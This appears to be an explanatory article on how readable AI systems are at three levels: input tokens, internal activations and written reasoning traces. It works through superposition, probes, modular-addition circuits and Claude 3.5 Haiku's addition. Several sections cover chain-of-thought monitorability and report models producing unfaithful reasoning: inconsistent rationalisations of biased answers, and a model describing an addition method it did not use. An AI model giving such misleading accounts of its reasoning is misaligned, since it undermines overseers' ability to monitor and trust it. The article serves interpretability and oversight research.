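# Readable input symbols, readable internal representations and readable reasoning traces in AI systems

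## Three things that can be readable: input symbols, activations and reasoning traces

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Nearly all current ones use a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers. Someone who wants to know how such a model arrived at an answer can look in three places. The first is the input symbols, the small units of text that the model receives and emits. The second is the activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes between input and output. The third is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is some working that many recent models write out before they answer.

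Input symbols are readable in the ordinary sense, and reasoning traces usually are too. How far this makes the whole system easier to understand depends on how the model processes the words internally. People often conclude from the readable text that the whole system must be readable, or nearly so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several large AI laboratories and safety institutes, is more cautious. It says that because language models work through human language, "one might hope they are easier to understand" than other kinds of AI.

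### One question on its way through a transformer

A user might ask a model "How long is the hypotenuse?" about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. Before the network processes the question, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Most current models use subword tokens, which are frequent chunks of text that are often only part of a word, though some models read single characters or bytes instead. An algorithm typically builds the subword vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. In an invented but typical example, the question becomes "How", " long", " is", " the", " hyp", "oten", "use" and "?". *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai et al., 2021), a history of tokenization, notes that such tokens no longer need to match units a linguist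 would recognise. The token "oten" means nothing in English, but a person can still read it as a string of letters.

The tokenizer then replaces each chunk with a number, so the network receives what Mielke and colleagues call "nothing but a sequence of integers". Suppose " hyp" is number 9,112. That number is only an index to a row in a large table, and the row holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers learned in training. The number 9,112 itself has nothing to do with triangles, and 9,113 could be a Thai syllable. If an engineer renumbered every token and reordered the rows to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

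Anyone who has the table can look up which chunk a row belongs to, but the numbers in the row are hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, explains why with a thought experiment. If we apply any reversible linear transformation to all the word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that come next, the numbers in the vectors change but the model behaves identically. So there is no reason to expect the fortieth number in a word vector to stand for anything in particular.

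The vectors then go through the layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so the vector at "use" takes in a weighted mixture of information from " hyp", "oten" and the other tokens before it. A feed-forward step then recombines the information at each position. After a few layers, the vector at "use" has little to do with the English verb. It may encode that the word was "hypotenuse", that this is a geometry problem, and that the legs are 3 and 4. Printed out, these activations would be thousands of decimals for each token at each layer. The table of token vectors would no longer help a person read them, because they are no longer rows of that table.

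After the final layer, the network scores the last vector against every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. These are readable again. For example, "By" might have a probability of 31 per cent and "The" 22 per cent, which shows a person what is likely to come next but not why. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network repeats the computation on the longer text. In a model trained to work before answering, the first few hundred or few thousand of these tokens are the reasoning trace. The model takes these tokens as input as it continues, so they act as working memory as well as output, and Korbak and colleagues argue that long serial reasoning in a transformer has to go through them. They add that people may still not be able to understand the reasoning, since a model could in principle use the words with quite different meanings.

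### Three features in two numbers

Researchers who try to read activations usually look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the activations encode. The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage and colleagues report that in large language models it seems to be rare for a feature to have a neuron (a single coordinate of the vector) to itself. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things.

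Their explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions. They demonstrated it in very small networks, which squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then try to restore it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU is an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. For three features that are equally important and equally rare, and only two numbers to hold them, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Call the features "French", "date" and "code", and leave out the constant b. Their directions are then

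- French: (1, 0)
- date: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only "date" is present, at strength 1, the network stores (−0.5, 0.87). To read the features back, it takes the dot product of this pair with each feature's direction and gets 1 for "date" and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the recovery is perfect. Recovery is inexact when features occur together. French and a date together give (0.5, 0.87), which reads back as both features at half strength. All three together give (0, 0), which is also what the network stores when no feature is present.

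This arrangement works well for the network as long as the features are sparse, that is, seldom present. If each of the three occurs independently in 5 per cent of inputs, exactly one is present about 13.5 per cent of the time and two or more only about 0.7 per cent. But the two numbers are hard for a person to interpret, because each depends on more than one feature. The first is 1 for French and −0.5 for a date or code, and the second is positive for a date and negative for code.

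Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so these models have room for a great many features. Researchers also have no list of those features in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, adds that rare features are the natural candidates to be stored this way, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare property. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how much of the toy geometry carries over to real networks.

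Researchers who know which property they are looking for can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. It is easy to infer too much from a probe's success. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They then fed the model's reasoning back to it and trained probes on the activations to detect whether the reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the words the model had just read.

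Li and colleagues therefore also intervened on the activations, holding them at their average value along the probe's direction for vulnerabilities while the model wrote again. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they used random directions. This is some evidence, though not strong (p = 0.051), that the direction plays a part in the computation.

### Lipton's condition

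Under one definition of transparency, a system is readable only if its input symbols are. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of transparency. One of them, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Lipton points out that the inputs must therefore be individually interpretable, which rules out some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. If a column of the data is labelled only "variable 217", nobody can explain the weight attached to it. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats the condition, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's scheme.

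Readable inputs are necessary for this kind of understanding but not sufficient, because the parameters and calculations must be readable too. The triangle network's three inputs have plain names, but neither of its two internal numbers has a meaning of its own. A patient reader can still understand that network because it is small enough to work through by hand. Lipton calls this property simulatability, and a model with billions of parameters lacks it. Lipton argues that deep networks do well on input readability because they work on raw or lightly processed data whose meaning is plain, but that nobody understands how the procedures that train them work.

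Readable parts can also mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk whose inputs and weights all look easy to explain. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The inference is therefore not logically valid. It could still hold as a rule of thumb if models with more readable input symbols tended to have more readable internal representations, but only measurements can show whether they do.

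### Four properties of a trace

Readers may draw the same inference even more readily from a reasoning trace in plain English, because the readable text is part of the process. Four terms distinguish the possible claims.

A trace is legible if a human reader can follow it. Its coverage is the extent to which it contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores both from 0 to 4 and illustrates the scale with examples about the hypotenuse of a 3-4-5 triangle. In each example, the question is in English and the final answer is 5.

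| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Full derivation, in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only the step √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, no mention of Pythagoras | 4 | 3 |
| Full derivation, in English | 4 | 4 |

The German trace scores 0 for legibility because Emmons and colleagues take the reader to be the person who asked the question. A stranger trace gets full marks both for legibility and for including the necessary reasoning. It correctly derives 5, then rejects that result in favour of an imaginary "Newton's law of triangles" and arrives at 2.92, but the answer that follows is 5. The scores don't measure whether the reasoning in the trace produced the answer.

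A trace is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a trace that is legible but not faithful. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the trace printed in the paper it reasons correctly from the hemispheres the two places are in. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model should have said yes, but it said no in 126 of 200 attempts, this time on the ground that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace seems plausible on its own, but the two are inconsistent about whether "south of" can be used to compare places on different continents.

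Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards one answer and then justifies it. Alternatively, the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls. Probes that found the bias partly encoded before the reasoning began are evidence against this alternative. Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the share that met their criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models.

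Evidence about whether a reasoning trace reflects how a model reached its answer is nearly always behavioural, because nobody can observe the whole computation and compare it with the text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses one such test: a predictor sees the model's answer and trace for one question and must predict its answer to a slightly altered version. A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that this order does not mean the reasoning caused the answer.

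Something is monitorable if an observer can use it to predict a property of interest, such as misbehaviour. This depends on the observer as much as on the trace. In the code-security study, Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label in 42 per cent of cases, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53 per cent. A second human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the first, so the information was available but the jury could not use it.

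Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat these properties as a sequence of conditions: the trace must exist and be necessary, be readable, be faithful, let a monitor catch harm, and add something beyond what the model's actions alone show. In their view, if an early condition fails, the later ones no longer matter. That may be too strict, since a monitor can sometimes catch harm from clues in a trace that otherwise describes the computation poorly. But in practice, a readable trace can still be hard to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described the trace of its Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative", and in the same document called the model's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models".

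### Readable to whom, and how does anyone know?

A claim that a system is readable needs to specify what is readable. Li and colleagues distinguish the activations, the raw reasoning trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user sees. A summary can drop hesitation and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, so a finding about the summary may not hold for the raw trace.

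Readability also depends on the reader. Developers can see the raw traces of their own models, but outsiders often cannot. Some companies have shared raw traces with the evaluation organisation METR under agreed terms, and Davies and Bearman want other qualified third parties to have such access. Language and expertise matter as well, since the German derivation is clear to people who read German but not to everyone else.

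Reading activations or reasoning traces can take more work than it seems. A probe needs labelled examples and access to the activations. Even a written trace can need explanation. When OpenAI published a report on misaligned activity by its agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to excerpts from the original traces. Davies and Bearman suggest it probably did so because readers would have struggled with the originals.

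The last question is how the reading was checked. A language model assigns the legibility scores, so Emmons and colleagues tested the grading by deliberately damaging good traces, either encoding the text or deleting steps, and confirmed that the right score fell. When they repeated the grading with a second model, the legibility of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, dropped from 97 to 94 per cent, while most of the other scores barely changed. For a probe, the equivalent checks are to compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, and to test whether intervening along its direction has a larger effect than intervening along random directions.

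## Addition in a small network and in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Addition is useful for comparing the three levels because anyone can read the question and check the answer. Researchers have looked closely at a tiny transformer that only adds numbers in modular arithmetic, and at Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, as it worked out 36 + 59. In both cases the questions and answers are plain numbers, but neither network adds the way children learn at school.

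### A network that adds on circles

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo p = 113. Later studies of arithmetic in neural networks still build on this work. The network receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and gives its answer at the "=". There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers used 30 per cent of them for training.

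The number tokens stand for 0 to 112, but nothing in the input marks 5 as larger than 4 or next to 6. The network has to learn any such relation from the correct answers it sees in training.

What it learns is to place the numbers on circles. Take a circle and a whole number k, called the frequency. The number a goes to the point at angle 2πka/p, which has the coordinates

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)).

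With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, as on a clock. With k = 2, each step is twice as long, so the numbers go round twice before returning to the start. Adding b to a means rotating a's point by b's angle. Because a full turn brings a point back to where it began, sums wrap around as modular addition requires.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines. But school trigonometry is enough to get the coordinates of the sum from the coordinates of the two numbers. Writing w for 2πk/p:

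- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and feed-forward steps compute these. The output step then compares the result with every candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can keep them as weights, and the comparison is only a weighted sum. The result is 1 if c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p and the angle is a whole number of turns. For any other c it is less than 1. The network does this on several circles and adds the results (with slightly different weights, which the formula leaves out):

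score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

### Working out 5 + 4 modulo 7

For example, when p = 7, the right answer to 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

On the circle with k = 1, the number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where 2 sits on this circle. Comparing it with all seven candidates, and doing the same for k = 2 and k = 3, gives these scores:

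| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One circle would have been enough to give 2 the highest score, but 1 and 3 would have scored fairly close to it. Different wrong candidates score close to the right one at each frequency, so their high scores cancel in the total.

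Using several frequencies matters more when p is 113. On a single circle, the two nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 and the right one 1, so a little noise could reverse the order. Of the 56 distinct frequencies available, the network of Nanda and colleagues learned to use five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, would score about 2.6.

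### How the researchers confirmed it

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue with a Fourier transform, which splits a varying quantity into waves of different frequencies. They applied it to the table of token vectors, following how the vectors change from 0 to 112. Only six frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The same waves appeared in the feed-forward layer. For 433 of the layer's 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation.

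A good fit does not prove that the network relies on the waves, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation, a technique called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, a measure of error. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the other frequencies were, on balance, making the network's output worse.

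The researchers ran a similar test on the feed-forward layer, where the circular method needs only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing (about 4.73). This is far stronger evidence than a successful probe could give, because it shows that the directions are both sufficient and necessary.

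During training, the network first memorised its training questions and failed on new ones. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, its loss on both kinds of question stayed flat while the circular method took shape in its weights, so this change could not be seen from its answers alone. Its performance on new questions suddenly improved only afterwards, an effect known as grokking.

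### Clocks, pizzas and less tidy solutions

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that this is only one of the ways transformers do modular addition. They trained many small networks on addition modulo 59 and compared the internal workings of those that learned the task.

Some networks used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others also put the numbers on circles, but averaged the two points instead of multiplying coordinates to add the angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which thin slice of the disc it falls in. The researchers call this method the Pizza because of these slices.

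The Pizza has a weakness that shows up in its scores:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the Clock's score. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both have the answer 2, and the Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

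This difference let Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two methods. They isolated one circle at a time in a network with attention fixed to be uniform. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. That network used several circles in parallel to compensate for the weak spots. It answered 33 per cent of questions correctly with one circle and 91 per cent with three. A standard transformer, with ordinary attention, behaved like a Clock. When the researchers gradually changed the attention from uniform to ordinary, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention.

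Many of the networks fitted neither description. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had token vectors arranged in a circle, as did 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those for later. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various circuits are versions of a single abstract algorithm. Even if that is right, the concrete computations differ enough that a researcher who knew only the task and the accuracy could not have said which one a given network used.

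### 36 + 59 inside a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku is much too large for anyone to examine weight by weight, and superposition makes its individual neurons hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the model's feed-forward layers with a second network, trained to reproduce those layers' output from up to 30 million features. On average, about 235 features are active at each token. People can label many of the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

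For a single prompt, the researchers then make the substitute match the original exactly. They copy the original's attention patterns and add an error term for the difference wherever the features fail to reproduce its activations. The result is simple enough to draw as an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. An arrow between two nodes shows how much the first contributes to the second, which is the first node's activity times the weight of the connection, so a feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Because the contributions to each feature add up, the researchers can trace an output back to its sources.

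Such a graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. An algorithm therefore keeps only the most influential nodes, typically a tenth of the total, and the researchers sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 to see what its features do in arithmetic. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature that responds to the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to the last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. The paper also describes what happens when the model adds 36 and 59.

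One path estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The estimate is off by 3, but this path doesn't need to be exact.

At the same time, another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 both feed a feature that responds to the combination, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the combination feature a lookup-table feature because the model has in effect memorised this entry of the one-digit addition table, much as people do. The paths then combine to produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

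(The more detailed graph of Ameisen and colleagues also has a path of intermediate precision, but it works on the same principle.)

The lookup step in the middle is there for a simple mathematical reason. Before its threshold is applied, a feature's activity is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a feature meant to detect sums of 5 directly is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, paired differently, so at least one of them must also activate the feature, although neither equals 5. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem, and later features can combine them.

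Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by interfering with Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path largely unaffected, and the model confidently gave 98. That is the expected answer if it kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model gave 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The separation of the two paths is better supported, since interfering with the rough-size features suppressed the size path and left the last digit alone.

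Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year of that volume. The feature was active where the model had to predict the year, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The input symbols are a title and a volume number, so a reader could easily miss that the model has to add.

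### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, 6 + 9 = 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before for the numbers, the lookup and the sum.

Even in this short exchange, the three levels differ in what they reveal about the model's method. The symbols "36 + 59" and "95" are clear, but they are compatible with any correct method. The activations hold an estimate of the sum's size and its last digit, which few people would guess from the symbols. The written account is also clear, and a reader could get the right answer from it, so it would do well on both legibility and coverage as a piece of reasoning, but it is mostly wrong about how the model produced the answer.

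The model's explanation isn't entirely wrong, since the model does have something that corresponds to "6 + 9 ends in 5". But it seems to have no separate step for the carried 1. A carry is necessary if the tens are added on their own, since 3 + 5 is only 8. The model instead estimates the size of the whole sum, which already includes the ones.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe the school method. It learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, and this could produce any circuit that worked, whether or not it matched those explanations.

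The model gave its account after answering, so the account is an explanation and not a reasoning trace. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, those words could have helped produce 95. The experiment shows that a model can describe a computation it did not perform, but finding out how often traces written before the answer are unfaithful takes a different kind of test.

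### How far to trust the graph

The graph is an interpretation of the activations and can be wrong, because it describes the substitute model, which may reach the same output by a different route from the original. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest set of features left a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. Error terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them, so they may hide part of the mechanism. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moves from one token to another but not why.

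Interventions reduce the risk but don't remove it. One layer after a change, the effects in the substitute and the original pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

The cases Lindsey and colleagues published also come from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition is probably among the easier cases, because the researchers could plot each feature over every possible question.

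The two paths are well supported, since changing them changed the answer in roughly the expected way. It is less certain that the model has no carrying step, because an incomplete graph could have missed one. Even if the model does carry, its account of its method is incomplete, because it leaves out the estimate of size.

### Number helices

Other research starts from how language models represent single numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the activations for a number combine a straight line, which tracks its size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix.

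On the circle of period 10, 36 has the same position as 6, 16 and 26, so the position gives the last digit. The circle of period 2 shows that 36 is even. The four circles each need a sine and a cosine, and the line needs one more number, so the full description takes nine numbers. The circles resemble those in the small network, but their periods mostly reflect the decimal system, whereas everything in the small network repeats after 113 because the task itself repeats after 113.

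To find out whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then overwrote part of its activations. Substituting the true activations for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, while substituting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. Nine components from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, raised it by 6.13, and a curve without any circles by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. The principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix doesn't capture.

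The researchers then followed the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of both numbers to the last token. The feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as a version of the Clock, but they could not isolate the crucial step that turns the coordinates of two numbers into the coordinates of their sum. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but acknowledge that it might use something closer to the Pizza, or several methods at once.

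It is unclear how this fits with the findings on Claude. Ameisen and colleagues see a good deal of agreement, since a circle of period 10 carries the same information as the last-digit path, and the slower components carry information about size. But some of their features don't fit, such as one for sums that begin with a 9, which no small set of waves describes well. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) goes further and describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a rough rule, without an overall procedure. One neuron it lists promotes the outputs 5, 005 and 05, which suggests a rule, but it also promotes 948, 891 and 349, which don't appear to fit one.

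These accounts may partly describe the same thing in different terms. The same mechanism could look like a helix when someone fits waves to it and like a collection of rules about last digits and sizes when someone examines one neuron at a time. The models and their tokenizers also differ. All three models in the helix study read a number such as 36 as one token, but Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately and must then combine the digits into a number. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews this literature and describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as still an open problem.

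### Whether readable symbols made the difference

One could cite these studies as evidence that readable inputs lead to readable internal representations. Addition is one of the best-understood computations in neural networks, and its symbols are about as unambiguous as symbols can be. The researchers may have succeeded because they knew exactly what each token meant.

Nanda and colleagues could test every possible question, and their Fourier transform depended on knowing which number each token stood for. If the labels had been shuffled, the circles would still have been in the network, but the waves would have disappeared from the transform until they restored the order. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, it no longer captured anything the model used. The grids used to interpret Claude's features also need known numbers along both sides.

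But in all these cases, the symbols helped the researchers check an idea about the activations without supplying the idea itself. Nothing in the tokens 5 and 4 suggests sines and cosines, and Nanda and colleagues describe the periodic patterns as surprising. They also report that analyzing their single-layer network took a great deal of manual work. The networks of Zhong and colleagues had equally clean symbols, but for most of these networks, the researchers did not try to explain the token vectors in detail.

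Modular multiplication is a particularly clear example because it uses the same symbols as modular addition. Networks learn it too, but researchers who applied the usual Fourier transform found a jumble of all frequencies. Earlier findings suggested that networks used a different and less interpretable algorithm for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the jumble came from the choice of transform. A transform suited to multiplication leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition.

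The conversion uses discrete logarithms, which can also be illustrated modulo 7. The powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so the logarithm of 5 is 5 and the logarithm of 4 is 4. Multiplying 5 by 4 means adding their logarithms modulo 6, which gives 3, and looking up 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6. In the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the numbers can be placed around a circle like the hours on a clock. Anyone who kept them in the usual order from 1 to 6 would see no simple pattern, so the researchers had to know this fact about multiplication already.

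A network can also develop this kind of structure without clean symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating network on modular addition, with pictures standing for the numbers. In the simplest version, where each number had a single picture, the network again developed periodic features and combined them according to the trigonometric identities. To find these features, the researchers needed to know which number each picture stood for. Their advantage came from knowing the task and its labels, which is possible whether the model receives tokens or pixels.

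With Claude, the input symbols could even have misled researchers. Two-digit decimal numbers suggest the column method, as does the model's own explanation. A researcher who looked only for a carried 1 might have missed the model's estimate of the total.

Most of what people want to know about language models is also harder to study than addition. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, each with an agreed answer, and they fit on a grid with one number along each side. Requests for medical advice are just as readable, but nobody can list them all or knows in advance which quantities to put along the sides of a grid.

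## Models that read characters or bytes, and subword models that can spell

In most of the arithmetic studies, each number reached the network as a single token. With ordinary prose, a subword tokenizer can leave pieces with no clear meaning, such as "oten". One remedy is to have the model read characters, bytes or meaningful parts of words instead. Researchers have built many such models, mainly to handle typos and languages that subword tokenizers serve badly, and some have claimed that these models are also easier to interpret. Few people use them yet. According to *Bolmo* (2025), which presents a way to convert subword models into byte models, all leading language models still relied on subwords at the end of 2025.

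### Four ways to cut a word

Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of a word morphemes. "Reaping" has two, the verb "reap" and the ending "-ing". The other kinds of unit need not match them:

| Kind of unit | "reaping" becomes | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Morphemes | reap, ing | 2 |
| Subword tokens | re, aping | 2 |
| Characters | r, e, a, p, i, n, g | 7 |
| Bytes | 72, 65, 61, 70, 69, 6E, 67 | 7 |

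The subword split is invented, but real tokenizers produce many like it. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) cites evidence that byte-pair encoding, the usual method, which merges frequent pairs, produces less morphologically meaningful tokens than any other algorithm compared.

A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits. Each English letter takes one byte, so English text splits in the same places whether a model reads characters or bytes. Other scripts need more bytes per character. Lee, Guo and Qiu (2022), in *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling*, give about two for Greek and about three for East Asian languages.

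A model that reads bytes receives Chinese in pieces that no reader of Chinese would recognise. For example, Unicode gives the character 猫, "cat", the number 732B in hexadecimal, or 0111 001100 101011 in binary. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, puts 1110 in front of the first group of digits and 10 in front of each of the others, which gives the three bytes E7, 8C and AB. None of these bytes is related to the character's meaning. E7 is also the first byte of every other character from 7000 to 7FFF. Changing the last byte from AB to AA produces 猪, "pig", and changing the first from E7 to E6 produces 挫, "to thwart".

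People often call models that read characters or bytes "tokenizer-free", but *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) objects to the name. The characters come from Unicode and the bytes from UTF-8, so a human-designed convention still determines the units.

Morphemes are the most readable of the four, but someone has to identify them, and annotated word lists exist mostly for a few well-studied languages. *MYTE* (2024) keeps the byte format but changes the encoding so that byte sequences follow morphemes. Some languages also have words that can't be cut cleanly into morphemes. The Arabic words for "book" (*kitāb*) and "writer" (*kātib*) share the root k-t-b, but each puts different vowels between the consonants, so no cut can isolate the root as one piece.

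### Where the small units become larger ones

Splitting text into smaller units makes the sequence longer. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical subword at around four bytes, so a byte model has about four times as many positions to process as a subword model for the same text.

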